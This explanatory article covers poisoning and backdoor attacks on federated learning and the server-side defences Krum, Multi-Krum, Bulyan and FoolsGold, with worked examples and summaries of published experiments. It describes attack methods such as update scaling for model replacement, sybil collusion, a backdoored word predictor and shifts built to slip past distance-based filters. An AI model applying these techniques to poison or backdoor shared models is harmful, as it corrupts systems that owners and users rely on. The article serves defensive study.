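# Magnitude and direction tests for poisoned updates in federated learning: Krum, FoolsGold, FLAME and related server-side defences

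## What does the server see, and why might a poisoned update look different?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many owners hold separately. Phones, hospitals or companies each train a copy of the model on their own records and send only the changes to its parameters to a central server, which combines them. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method's name and basic algorithm. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) listed Google's Gboard phone keyboard and Apple's "Hey Siri" voice classifier among the products that already used it.

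The server never sees the participants' data, only the list of numbers that each participant sends. This protects their privacy, but it also means that a participant can send anything. Someone who controls a phone can train on false labels, or skip training and make up the numbers, and the server receives a list like any other. One family of defences, which includes Krum, FoolsGold and FLAME, compares the size and direction of the lists, then discards, shrinks or down-weights those that look out of place.

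### One round of training

The participants are the clients. Training proceeds in rounds, and a typical round has five steps:

1. The server picks some of the clients that are available.
2. It sends them the current global model.
3. Each client trains that model on its own data for a short while, usually by stochastic gradient descent, which nudges the parameters again and again in whatever direction reduces the error on a small batch of examples.
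4. Each client subtracts the global model from its newly trained one and sends the difference, its update. The server averages the updates.
5. The server adds the average to the global model, and the next round starts from the result.

Avent and colleagues estimate that a system running on phones might draw 50 to 5,000 devices per round from a population of at least a million, for 500 to 10,000 rounds. A group of hospitals or banks might have 2 to 100 clients, most of which take part in every round.

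McMahan and colleagues weighted each client by how much data it held. But a client can lie about that, as Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLAME*, point out, so work on poisoning usually gives every client the same weight. With n clients in a round and updates u₁ to uₙ, the rule for the new global model is then

G_new = G + (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

An aggregation rule is any function that turns the received updates into one change to the global model. Plain averaging is the default, and the defences replace it or add steps around it.

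Honest updates agree more closely when clients have similar data. If every client's examples come from the same distribution, as when one large dataset is shuffled and split among them, the data are IID (independent and identically distributed) and honest updates point in roughly the same direction. Data on phones are non-IID because people type about different things, and some type far more than others.

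### An update as a vector

An update holds one number for each model parameter, often millions in total. This list is a vector, with a length and a direction. The arithmetic is the same for any number of parameters, so suppose the model has only two. One client sends a = (3, 4) and another sends b = (4, 3).

The magnitude, or L2 norm, is the ordinary length: ‖a‖ = √(3² + 4²) = 5, and b has length 5 too. The Euclidean distance between them is the length of their difference, √((3 − 4)² + (4 − 3)²) ≈ 1.4. Cosine similarity multiplies the vectors entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by both lengths: (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 0.96. A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 perpendicular and −1 opposite, so these two updates nearly agree. (Many papers use cosine distance, which is 1 minus the similarity.)

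Now multiply b by ten, to get (40, 30). Its length is 50 and its distance from a jumps to about 45, but the cosine similarity is still 0.96. Turn b instead, to (4, −3), and its length is still 5 while the cosine similarity drops to 0 and the distance rises to about 7.1. So cosine similarity ignores length, length ignores direction, and Euclidean distance reacts to both:

‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2‖a‖‖b‖ × (cosine similarity)

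*FedSurrogate* (2026) compares the directions of clients' updates, using cosine distance, because update lengths vary a lot when clients hold different amounts of data, and a Euclidean distance test would be affected by that variation.

### What an attacker wants, and how it gets in

An untargeted attack tries to make the model worse in general. In the extreme case, the attacker is a Byzantine client, a term from distributed computing for a participant that may send anything. A backdoor attack is narrower and tries to make the model give the attacker's chosen answer on certain inputs while behaving normally on all others. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) trained an image classifier to label green cars as birds, and a word predictor to finish "search online using" with "Bing". The attacker doesn't need to alter the photo or the sentence to trigger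 the backdoor. Because main-task accuracy (accuracy on ordinary inputs) barely changes, the usual quality checks can miss a backdoor completely. The attack success rate is the share of the attacker's chosen inputs that get the attacker's answer.

An attacker can poison an update in two ways. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts a client's training examples and lets the normal training code run. In update poisoning (often called "model poisoning"), the attacker controls the client's software and can alter the update itself. Data poisoning changes the update too, so Avent and colleagues treat it as a special case of update poisoning, and a defence against arbitrary updates would cover both.

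An attacker who can alter updates directly can succeed with far fewer clients than one who can only poison training data. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that altering the updates of 1% of clients gave the same high backdoor accuracy as poisoning only the training data of 20%.

### Why averaging gives no protection

Suppose ten clients have equal weight and one is malicious. The attacker has trained a backdoored model X, which differs from the current global model by (5, 3). If the attacker sends (5, 3), the server divides it by ten, so it moves the global model by only (0.5, 0.3), and the other nine clients determine most of the result. The attacker therefore multiplies its update by ten and sends (50, 30). The server's division cancels the multiplication, and the new global model is X plus one tenth of the sum of the honest updates.

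Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this model replacement. The leftover term does the attacker little harm late in training, they argue, because by then the honest updates differ mainly in idiosyncratic ways and roughly cancel. (If they do cancel, they can't all be pointing the same way either, so a tight bundle of honest updates with one stray among them is an idealisation.)

An attacker that knew the other nine updates could remove the leftover term too. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, prove this in general. For the plain average, a client that wants the result to be some vector v sends

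n·v − (the sum of all the other updates)

and the average is exactly v. The same trick works for any weighted sum with fixed non-zero weights, so reweighting the clients in advance doesn't help. The server would have to set the malicious client's weight to zero, and for that it needs to know which client is malicious.

In practice, a rough version of the attack is enough. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' 2018 CIFAR-10 experiments, the server's settings gave each selected client a weight of 1/100, so the attacker multiplied its update by 100. One malicious client, selected in a single round, immediately raised backdoor accuracy to almost 100% and left main-task accuracy unchanged. The backdoor then gradually faded as honest clients kept training. In the same single-round setting, poisoned data without the scaling failed to introduce the backdoor.

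*Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018) tested an attack very close to the ten-client example, on small images of clothing. One client multiplied its update by ten in every round to get a particular sandal classified as a sneaker. After three rounds the global model was highly confident in the wrong answer, and it still learned the rest of the task well. But the malicious client's own model was much less accurate on held-out data than the global model. The distance between its update and the honest ones also kept shrinking over the rounds, while the distances among honest updates stayed roughly constant. Bhagoji and colleagues concluded that a server could detect the attack by checking either the accuracy or the distances, and then built a stealthier attack.

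*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) rates model replacement as potentially very effective but less realistic in practical systems, since it assumes a stronger attacker than gradual data poisoning does. That seems fair as far as access is concerned, because the attacker has to change what the client software sends. Averaging is still vulnerable, though, because an attacker can also succeed without scaling any updates, by participating several times.

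Client identities that one attacker controls are called sybils. In *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) trained a classifier of handwritten digits with ten honest clients, each holding the images of one digit. They then added sybils that labelled images of 1s as 7s. With one sybil, the final model classified 35.9% of the test 1s as 7s. With two, the figure rose to 96.2%, while accuracy on the other digits fell only from 90.2% to 88.8%. Only one honest client had correctly labelled 1s, so the two sybils outnumbered it. This split of the data is extreme, but the result shows that checking only the length of updates isn't enough.

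### Three shapes of poisoned update

Nguyen and colleagues sort backdoored models into three types. The first has the wrong angle, which happens when the attacker trains hard on the backdoor, with a large share of poisoned examples or many passes over them. The second points in roughly the right direction but is far too long, as in model replacement. The third is close to the honest models in both angle and length, because the attacker has constrained its training or scaled the result down. Their drawing shows the weights of whole local models. The table applies the same idea to updates, using the numbers above and the honest update (3, 4) for comparison.

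| Update | Length | Distance from (3, 4) | Cosine similarity with (3, 4) | Test that could catch it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, (4, 3) | 5 | 1.4 | 0.96 | none should |
| Wrong angle, (4, −3) | 5 | 7.1 | 0 | cosine similarity; distance |
| Excessive length, (50, 30) | 58.3 | 53.7 | 0.93 | length; distance |
| Close in both, (5, 3) | 5.8 | 2.2 | 0.93 | none reliably |

The last two rows show the same attack before and after scaling. The unscaled update passes for an honest one but has only a tenth of the effect. Scaling gives it the full effect but makes it by far the longest vector in the round. Most of the protection that magnitude and direction tests can offer comes from forcing the attacker to choose between the two. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) measures an attack's strength by the expected distance between a malicious update and the honest ones, and observes that whether an existing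 defence succeeds depends on this distance.

Fung and colleagues argue that an update's direction is harder to disguise than its magnitude. An attacker can rescale an update freely, but turning it away from the malicious objective weakens the attack. This argument is good when the attack needs a large change of direction, but weaker when the backdoor is compatible with a nearly honest update. Nguyen and colleagues accept that no filter is certain to find all such updates, so FLAME also adds random noise to the averaged model.

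For excessive length there is a remedy that doesn't require the server to decide who is malicious. Norm clipping sets a bound S and shrinks any longer update to that length without changing its direction:

u_clipped = u × min(1, S / ‖u‖)

With S = 5, the update (50, 30) becomes about (4.3, 2.6), and after division by ten it moves the global model by about (0.43, 0.26) instead of (5, 3). Whatever they send, f malicious clients out of n can move the average by a distance of at most f × S / n, which here is 0.5 for one client in ten.

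The update (4, −3) has length 5, so clipping does not change it. Nor would clipping change the updates from Fung and colleagues' sybils if they were of ordinary length. S is also hard to choose, because a high bound lets the attacker scale up to it, while a low one shrinks honest updates and the model learns less.

### What the defences take for granted

All of this assumes an honest server. Blanchard and colleagues assume that the server is reliable, and Fung and colleagues assume that no attacker has compromised it. The server must also be able to inspect each update separately, which it can't do under secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of the updates. The server has no access to clients' data, and Fung and colleagues assume that it has no test data of its own either. Under that assumption, it can't run the accuracy check that exposed the boosted updates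 in Bhagoji and colleagues' experiment, so it can only compare the updates with one another.

The server usually judges an update by comparing it with the others, which is why defences assume that malicious clients are a minority. Nguyen and colleagues require fewer than half, and Krum's proof requires slightly fewer still, with 2f + 2 < n, where f of the n clients are malicious. If attackers outnumber honest clients, the honest updates become the outliers. Sybils, which are multiple clients controlled by one attacker, make this the most doubtful assumption, at least where anyone can easily register new clients. Fung and colleagues drop it and assume instead that at least one honest client holds examples of each class the model distinguishes.

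Threat models also differ in how much the attacker knows. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and shapes its updates to pass. Bagdasaryan and colleagues assume such an attacker, following the standard cryptographic principle that security shouldn't depend on keeping the method secret. Nguyen and colleagues assume one too. Blanchard and colleagues go further and let the malicious clients see every honest update before choosing their own.

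## How does Krum choose an update by distance, and what does its proof guarantee?

A single malicious client can control a plain average, so under Krum, Blanchard and colleagues' aggregation rule, the server instead applies only the update that lies closest to its nearest neighbours. In *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), the conference version of their paper, they argue that Krum is the first provably Byzantine-resilient algorithm for distributed stochastic gradient descent.

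### The rule

A simpler rule than Krum's adds up each update's squared distances to all the others and picks the update with the smallest total. Blanchard and colleagues point out that this works against one malicious client but fails against two that collude. For example, if nine clients each send a single number, six honest clients might send 1, two malicious ones −15 and a third malicious one −3, which is the average of all nine. An honest client's total is 4² + 2 × 16² = 528. The total for −3 is 6 × 4² + 2 × 12² = 384, so the rule picks −3. The two values of −15 are too far from the rest to be picked, but they pull the average away from the honest updates and towards −3.

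Another option is to check every group of n − f updates and average the most tightly packed one. This resists poisoned updates much better, but the number of groups can become enormous. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) calculates that with 57 clients, 27 of them malicious, a server checking a billion groups per second would need more than five months for one round. With seven clients, three of them malicious, there are only 35 groups, and *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Guirguis, 2019) describes a system built on this method.

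Krum combines the two ideas. It adds up distances, but only to an update's nearest neighbours:

score(i) = the sum of ‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖² over the n − f − 2 updates uⱼ nearest to uᵢ

Krum selects the update with the lowest score. In the nine-client example, f is 3, so each client's score counts four neighbours. An honest client scores 0, the client at −3 scores 4 × 4² = 64, and the remote values no longer affect either score.

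Krum requires 2f + 2 < n, so each list of n − f − 2 neighbours is longer than f. At least one neighbour on every list is therefore honest, however the malicious clients coordinate. The server compares every pair of updates, so the work grows with n² times the number of parameters.

### Five clients, worked through

With n = 5 and f = 1, each update counts its two nearest neighbours. Four honest clients send (1.0, 1.0), (1.2, 0.9), (0.8, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.2), and a malicious one sends (−3, −3). The first honest update is at squared distance 0.05 from each of the other three honest updates, so it scores 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10. The malicious update's two nearest neighbours are at squared distances 31.25 and 32. The last column of the table shows the scores if the malicious client sends (1.0, 0.95) instead.

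| Update | Score, malicious update at (−3, −3) | Score, malicious update at (1.0, 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| (1.0, 1.0) | **0.10** | 0.0525 |
| (1.2, 0.9) | 0.15 | 0.0925 |
| (0.8, 1.1) | 0.15 | 0.1125 |
| (1.1, 1.2) | 0.15 | 0.1225 |
| Malicious | 63.25 | **0.045** |

In the second case, Krum selects the malicious update. Krum judges updates only by how close they are to one another, so an attacker who knows roughly where the honest updates lie can place its own among them. Here that does little harm, because (1.0, 0.95) is only about 0.1 away from the honest average. The selected update has to stay close to the honest ones, which leaves an attacker little room with two parameters but far more with millions.

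Krum also discards many honest updates, because it uses only one client's update per round. In the reviews NIPS published of *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), a reviewer noted that Krum performs much worse than averaging when there is no attack and is worth using only once about a third of the clients are malicious.

Multi-Krum discards fewer updates than Krum by averaging the m updates with the lowest scores. With m = 4 and the malicious update at (−3, −3), it averages exactly the four honest updates. With the malicious update at (1.0, 0.95), it averages that one with three honest ones, so the malicious client gets a quarter of the weight instead of all of it. Blanchard and colleagues described a slower version, in which the server runs Krum m times, setting aside the winner each time. They sketched a proof for that version and left open whether scoring once and keeping the m best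 is also safe. People now usually use "Multi-Krum" to mean the faster version, which scores once.

### The resilience theorem

Krum's proof covers a simplified form of federated learning. In each round, an honest client sends a gradient, the direction in which the model's error rises fastest, estimated from a random batch of examples. The server then takes a small step in the opposite direction. A federated client takes many such steps before it reports, so the theorem doesn't carry over to it directly. All honest clients draw their examples from the same distribution, so their gradients scatter at random around the true gradient g. If the model has d parameters and the noise in each parameter's entry is about σ, a typical honest gradient lies about √d·σ from g.

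Blanchard and colleagues call a rule (α, f)-Byzantine resilient, for an angle α below 90 degrees, if its output F meets two conditions whatever the f malicious clients send:

1. The expected output satisfies E[F] · g ≥ (1 − sin α)‖g‖² > 0. On average, then, the step has a substantial component along the true gradient.
2. The second, third and fourth moments of the output's length, meaning the averages of ‖F‖², ‖F‖³ and ‖F‖⁴, stay within bounds set by the honest gradients' own moments. This rules out rare but enormous steps.

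The theorem is that Krum has this property if 2f + 2 < n and

η(n, f) · √d·σ < ‖g‖

where

η(n, f) = √( 2 × [ n − f + (f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1)) / (n − 2f − 2) ] )

The angle α then follows from sin α = η(n, f)·√d·σ / ‖g‖. The true gradient g must therefore be more than η(n, f) times as long as √d·σ, the noise in one client's estimate.

The five-client example meets the condition. The honest updates average about (1.03, 1.05), a vector of length 1.47, and their typical error is about 0.21. With η(5, 1) ≈ 4.2, the left side of the condition is about 0.9, which is less than 1.47, and α is about 38 degrees.

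A malicious update can win only if its score is no higher than that of any honest update, so the proof bounds the honest scores. Each honest update's neighbour list leaves out f + 1 of the other updates, and only f clients are malicious, so at least one of the updates left out is honest. Any malicious update on the list must be no farther away than that honest one. Distances between honest updates therefore bound every honest score, and the malicious winner's score falls under the same bound. From this, Blanchard and colleagues show that Krum's expected output lies within η·√d·σ of g. The median of a list of numbers is safe for a similar reason, since it always lies between two honest values when fewer than half the numbers are corrupted.

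### How often training meets the condition

For n = 20 and f = 4, the fraction in the formula is (4 × 14 + 16 × 15) / 10 = 29.6, so

η = √(2 × (16 + 29.6)) ≈ 9.55

The true gradient must be about nine and a half times as long as the typical error in a single client's estimate. With f = 8, the most that Krum allows among 20 clients, this ratio, η, rises to about 28.

Bigger batches reduce the noise slowly, because averaging over b examples divides it by only √b. A client whose noise is as long as the gradient would need a batch 91 times larger to meet the condition. As the model approaches a minimum, the gradient shrinks towards zero, but the noise generally doesn't unless the model fits every example perfectly. Training with large batches can therefore meet the condition early on, but will usually stop meeting it later.

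Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge this. Their convergence theorem assumes the condition at every point and concludes that the gradient goes to zero, but they advise reading it more loosely, as a guarantee that the model reaches a region where ‖g‖ is at most about η·√d·σ and the error landscape is "almost flat". Inside that region, malicious clients can exploit the noise to bias the server's choice. With 20 clients, the gradient there can still be large. A plain average of the 16 honest gradients has a typical error of only √d·σ / 4, and the guarantee can stop applying while the gradient is still 38 times that size.

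In *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021), El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault call the need for sufficiently low variance the main weakness that researchers have identified in current defences, after two attacks that often stopped models from even fitting their training data. Clients can reduce the noise relative to the signal by sending a running average of their recent gradients (momentum). In *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021), Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues proved that no aggregation rule can satisfy a condition of this kind when clients add random noise to protect their users' privacy, because the added noise stays the same size while the gradient shrinks to zero.

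The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Krum may still work on noisier updates, though this theorem doesn't guarantee it.

### A later measure: (f, κ)-robustness

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, proposed a definition that avoids the condition on noise altogether. An aggregation rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for any n vectors and any group S of n − f of them,

‖F − mean(S)‖² ≤ κ × (average squared distance of the vectors in S from mean(S))

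The server doesn't know which n − f clients are honest, so the bound has to hold for every possible group of that size. The number κ limits how far the output can be from the average of the honest updates, relative to how much those updates disagree. The bound therefore lets an attacker move the output further from that average when the honest updates are more scattered.

This leads to a bound on training error when clients compute gradients on all their data, so that there is no batch noise. Let G² bound the average squared distance between the honest clients' gradients and their mean. Allouah and colleagues prove that after T rounds the squared length of the remaining gradient is at most 4κG² plus a term that shrinks like 1/T. If the clients' data are identical, G is zero and training converges fully, but otherwise the bound allows an error proportional to κ however long training runs.

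No rule can get κ below f/(n − 2f). For example, suppose that 16 of 20 clients send 0, the other 4 send 1, and f = 4. If the 16 are the honest ones, they agree perfectly, so the rule must return 0. If instead the 4 are honest and 4 of the 16 are malicious, the server receives the same 20 numbers, so the rule returns 0 again. The honest average is then 0.25 and the honest variance 0.1875, so the squared error is 0.0625, which is a third of the variance and matches f/(n − 2f) = 4/12.

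For Krum, Allouah and colleagues prove κ = 6(1 + f/(n − 2f)), which is 8 for 20 clients with 4 malicious. Their version of Krum counts one more neighbour than the original, which raises its tolerance to any f below n/2. Unlike the lower limit, which goes to zero as the malicious share shrinks, Krum's κ stays above 6 even with one attacker among thousands. Some error is unavoidable for a rule that returns one client's update, because even an honest update is typically about as far from the honest average as the honest updates are spread.

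*Fixing by Mixing* avoids this problem by adding a step before Krum, called nearest neighbour mixing, in which the server replaces each update with the average of its n − f nearest updates (itself included). The new constant is at most 8f(κ + 1)/(n − f), which goes to zero as f/n does. With 4 malicious clients out of 20, this bound is 18, worse than Krum's 8, but with 4 out of 100 it is about 2.4, against Krum's 6.3. The extra step improves the proved bound only when fewer than about a tenth of the clients are malicious.

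The corresponding bound for Multi-Krum is recent. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, define κ* as the smallest κ that works for a given rule, and prove limits on it from both sides. For 20 clients with 4 malicious, their formulas and the earlier ones give:

| Rule | Proved limits on κ |
|---|---|
| Any rule | at least 0.33 |
| Krum, as bounded by Allouah and colleagues | at most 8 |
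| Krum, as bounded by Bareilles and colleagues | 1.29 to 7.8 |
| Multi-Krum averaging 16 updates | 1.33 to 4.4 |

The 2026 paper by Bareilles and colleagues is the first to bound κ for the usual form of Multi-Krum. They describe it as the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, but proofs under the older (α, f) definition date from 2019, and *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) contains one for a slightly adapted Multi-Krum under a criterion closely related to (f, κ)-robustness. The bound is consistent with practitioners' preference for Multi-Krum over Krum, but the ranges in the table overlap, so it doesn't prove that Multi-Krum is more robust in the worst case.

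### Guessing f

All of these rules need a value for f, which the server has to guess. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) analyses the harm a wrong guess causes.

If the server's guess for f is too low, the damage can be unlimited. In the nine-client example, running Krum with f = 0 makes each client count seven neighbours instead of four, and every list then includes at least one of the remote values at −15. An honest client now scores 4² + 16² = 272 and the client at −3 scores 6 × 4² + 12² = 240, so −3 wins again. By sending values even farther away, the attacker can move the winner as far as it likes. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that a rule built to withstand a certain number of malicious clients may give no protection against more, and that training can then diverge.

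Accuracy falls if the server's guess f̂ for the number of malicious clients is too high. A rule that must withstand f̂ malicious clients has to return the common value whenever n − f̂ updates agree, so it ignores the other f̂ clients even if they are all honest. Chen and colleagues show that, with f clients actually malicious, the best achievable κ grows in proportion to f̂/(n − f − f̂). For Krum they prove a constant of 6(n − f)/(n − f − f̂). With 20 clients, 4 of them malicious, this constant is 8 if the server guesses 4 and 12 if it guesses 8.

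Their experiments used a different rule, the trimmed mean, which drops the f̂ largest and f̂ smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest. Sixteen clients trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, and in the attacked runs four of them sent random noise. With moderately non-IID data, accuracy was 24% when f̂ was 3, 74.2% when it was 4, the correct guess, and 72.5% when it was 7. Overestimating lowered accuracy far more when clients' data differed strongly. In that setting, with no attackers, accuracy fell from 65.6% when f̂ was 0 to 43.4% when it was 7.

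It seems better to guess too high than too low, and how much a high guess hurts depends mostly on how much the clients' data differ. The results might be different for Krum, though, and random noise is one of the crudest attacks.

### Room for a large change in one parameter

Krum's distances are sums over all the parameters. El Mhamdi and colleagues observed in 2018 that such a sum can't distinguish an update that differs slightly from the others in every parameter from one that differs enormously in a single parameter. Honest updates differ slightly in every parameter, and in a large model these small differences add up to a long distance. An attacker can make a large change to one parameter and stay within that same distance.

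A rough calculation shows how much room this leaves. Suppose again that honest updates have noise σ in each of d parameters, with n = 20 and f = 4. Two honest updates are then about 2dσ² apart in squared distance. Let all four malicious clients send the same vector, the true gradient with one parameter shifted by r, which is about dσ² + r² from each honest update. Krum counts 14 neighbours:

- An honest update scores about 14 × 2dσ² = 28dσ².
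- A malicious update has three identical copies at distance zero, so it scores about 11 × (dσ² + r²).

Krum selects the malicious update as long as its shift r is below about 1.24·√d·σ. In a model with d = 80,000 parameters, the attacker can therefore shift one parameter by about 350 times its normal noise. With the most attackers Krum tolerates, n = 2f + 3, the same calculation gives √(f·d)·σ, which matches the growth rate that El Mhamdi and colleagues derived.

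This doesn't contradict Krum's theorem, because the chosen update can still point, on average, in roughly the right direction, and training can still converge to a region where the gradient is small. But a neural network has many such regions, and some of them give useless models. One wildly wrong parameter can push the model into one of these and keep it there.

El Mhamdi and colleagues tested this with an attacker that reads the honest gradients, averages them, and adds the largest change to one parameter that the server's rule will still accept. They note that the attacker could also estimate the average from its own data. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they used 30 honest and 27 malicious clients and stopped the attack after 50 rounds. The model trained with Krum was still ineffective 950 rounds later. On CIFAR-10, with 21 honest and 18 malicious clients and an attack that never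 stopped, Krum's accuracy was down by 33% after 1,000 rounds. Those malicious shares are close to the most that Krum allows, but the attack also succeeded on MNIST with only 9 malicious clients out of 39. Lowering the learning rate to a fifth let Krum withstand the attack but made training much slower.

Krum has a related weakness because it returns one client's update whole. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) proves that no such rule can withstand corruption spread across parameters. If each of five clients sends one corrupted number, each in a different position, every parameter still has four good values, but Krum has to pick an update that contains a corrupted number.

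### Bulyan

El Mhamdi and colleagues' answer was Bulyan, which adds a check on each parameter. It has two steps:

1. The server runs Krum repeatedly, setting the winner aside each time, until it has selected n − 2f updates.
2. For each parameter separately, it finds the median of the selected values and averages the n − 4f values closest to that median.

With 20 clients and f = 4, Bulyan selects 12 updates and, for each parameter, averages the 4 values closest to the median. At most 4 of the 12 updates are malicious, so the median always lies within the range of the honest values, and an extreme value is too far from it to enter the average. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that, if the noise is spread evenly over the parameters, each parameter of the result stays, on average, within a constant multiple of σ of any honest client's value. Krum allows a deviation √d times larger.

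For this, Bulyan requires n ≥ 4f + 3, so that honest updates keep a clear majority among those selected. Among 20 clients Krum can tolerate 8 malicious ones and Bulyan only 4, and the five clients of the earlier example are too few to use Bulyan at all, since it needs seven to withstand one attacker. (Taken literally, the last two selections draw on only 2f + 2 and 2f + 1 updates, which is below Krum's own minimum. The second step can cope with this, because it already allows for f malicious updates among those selected, but the argument that Bulyan inherits Krum's angle guarantee is weaker for it.)

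In the experiments with 9 malicious clients out of 39, Bulyan did as well on MNIST and CIFAR-10 as averaging only the honest updates. Without an attack, it learned more slowly than averaging when clients used very small batches, but most of the gap closed at about 24 images per batch on MNIST and 36 on CIFAR-10. Its running time grows at the same rate as Krum's.

Bulyan limits how far an attacker can shift each parameter to roughly σ, the noise in honest updates, but the attacker can still shift every parameter by that much in a direction it chooses. Across all d parameters, these shifts add up to a distance of about √d·σ, which is as far as a typical honest update lies from the true gradient.

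## How does FoolsGold treat similarity as a sign of collusion?

Krum and Bulyan favour updates that lie close to many others. This helps an attacker who controls many clients, because sybils with a single goal send similar updates. In FoolsGold, which Fung and colleagues proposed in 2018, the server instead reduces the weight of clients whose updates are too similar.

FoolsGold assumes that honest clients hold different data, so their updates point in different directions. Sybils keep pushing the model the same way, for instance towards classifying 1s as 7s. A larger group of sybils can defeat Krum by outnumbering the honest clients, but it also gives FoolsGold more near-duplicate updates to detect. The server therefore needs neither an estimate of f, the number of malicious clients, nor an honest majority.

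### The algorithm

In every round, the server does the following:

1. It adds each client's new update to the sum of that client's earlier updates. The total is the client's history, Hᵢ.
2. It computes the cosine similarity csᵢⱼ between every two histories, giving more weight to the parameters that matter most for the model's predictions.
3. It finds each client's highest similarity to any other client, vᵢ = maxⱼ csᵢⱼ.
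4. Wherever vⱼ is greater than vᵢ, it multiplies csᵢⱼ by vᵢ/vⱼ. Fung and colleagues call this pardoning.
5. It gives each client a provisional weight αᵢ = 1 − maxⱼ csᵢⱼ, using the pardoned similarities.
6. It divides all the weights by the largest, so that at least one client has a weight of 1.
7. It replaces each weight with κ × (ln(αᵢ / (1 − αᵢ)) + 0.5), then raises negative results to 0 and lowers results above 1 to 1. The logarithm is the logit function, and κ is a setting that Fung and colleagues kept at 1 in their experiments.
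8. It multiplies each client's new update by the client's weight and adds the results to the global model.

Each client's weight acts as its own learning rate. The published version of FoolsGold sums the weighted updates in its last step, but *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (Werthenbach and Pouwelse, 2023) describes a version that divides by the total weight, which gives a weighted average.

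Summing each client's updates over rounds makes the goal that sybils share easier to detect. Suppose that in each round two sybils' updates have a common part of length 1, and each also contains random noise of length 2 from its choice of training examples. Their cosine similarity in a single round is only about 0.2. After 100 rounds the common parts add up to a length of 100. The noise points in a different direction each time and adds up to only about 20, so the similarity is about 0.96.

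FoolsGold gives more weight to important parameters when it compares updates, to stop sybils from hiding their similarity by changing unimportant ones. In a classifier of handwritten digits, some parameters belong to pixels near the edge of the image, which are black in almost every example. Changing these parameters hardly affects any prediction, so sybils could fill them with random numbers and look different from one another without weakening their attack. The server judges a parameter's importance by its size in the output layer of the global model, and either ignores the small parameters or weights every parameter by its size. In a deep network it compares only the output layer, because Fung and colleagues found the inner layers harder to interpret.

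### Two sybils and one honest client

Suppose that two sybils have a similarity of 0.98 to each other, and one honest client has a similarity of 0.2 to both.

| | Each sybil | Honest client |
|---|---|---|
| Highest similarity | 0.98 | 0.2 |
| After pardoning | 0.98 | 0.2 × 0.2/0.98 ≈ 0.04 |
| Provisional weight | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| After rescaling | 0.021 | 1 |
| Final weight | 0 | 1 |

For the sybils, the logit step gives ln(0.021/0.979) + 0.5 ≈ −3.3, which the server raises to 0. For the honest client, the logarithm is infinite, so the server lowers the result to 1.

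Without the logit step, each sybil would keep a weight of 0.021. Two sybils at that weight would be harmless, but 990 would have a combined weight of about 21, twice that of ten honest clients. With κ = 1, the logit step gives a weight of 0 to any client whose rescaled weight is below about 0.38 and a weight of 1 to any client above about 0.62.

Pardoning does not change the final weights here, but it would if an honest client happened to resemble the sybils. For example, a second honest client with a similarity of 0.6 to both sybils and almost none to the first honest client would end with a weight of 0.5 without pardoning and 1 with it.

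Fung and colleagues also argue that training converges under FoolsGold. If the sybils' weights go to 0 and the honest clients' weights to 1, training proceeds as it would on the honest clients' data alone. For κ = 1, their conditions require sybils to end up more than about 0.62 similar to one another and honest clients to stay below about 0.38. For other values of κ, the cut-offs in their appendix don't follow from their formula for the weights. The guarantee is much weaker than Krum's, which covers anything the malicious clients might send. It assumes that all sybils move towards the same ideal update, and an informed attacker would try to break that assumption.

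### The original experiments

Fung and colleagues tested FoolsGold on four datasets: MNIST digits, VGGFace2 photographs of ten people's faces, KDDCup records of network traffic, and Amazon product reviews. They trained simple one-layer classifiers on all but the faces, for which they used two pretrained deep networks with 727,000 and 128 million parameters. Each class belonged entirely to one honest client, so there were 10 honest clients for MNIST and VGGFace2, 23 for KDDCup and 50 for Amazon. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2020), in *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings*, a revised version of the work, list five attacks:

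| Attackers | Attack | Datasets |
|---|---|---|
| One client | one class relabelled as another | all four |
| Five sybils | the same | all four |
| Five groups of five sybils | five different relabellings at once | MNIST, VGGFace2, Amazon |
| Sybils sharing one target class | five kinds of malicious traffic relabelled as normal | KDDCup |
| 990 sybils against 10 honest clients | 1s relabelled as 7s | MNIST |

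FoolsGold stopped most of these attacks, including the one with 990 sybils, and kept accuracy high. It did worst against the attack from a single client. On MNIST, Fung and colleagues also had five sybils try every possible relabelling of one digit as another, and the highest attack success rate was 2%.

These main runs used a reduced version of the algorithm without the history or the parameter weighting, so the server compared only the current round's updates. That was enough because each honest client held a different class, which makes honest updates about as different as they can be. Fung and colleagues tested the history separately on MNIST, with five sybils that trained on one example at a time and mixed in 20% honest data to make their updates more varied. The attack succeeded only without the history. Removing the logit step let the attack with the 990 sybils succeed. Removing pardoning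 raised the error rate on KDDCup, especially for the attacked classes, although the attack failed either way.

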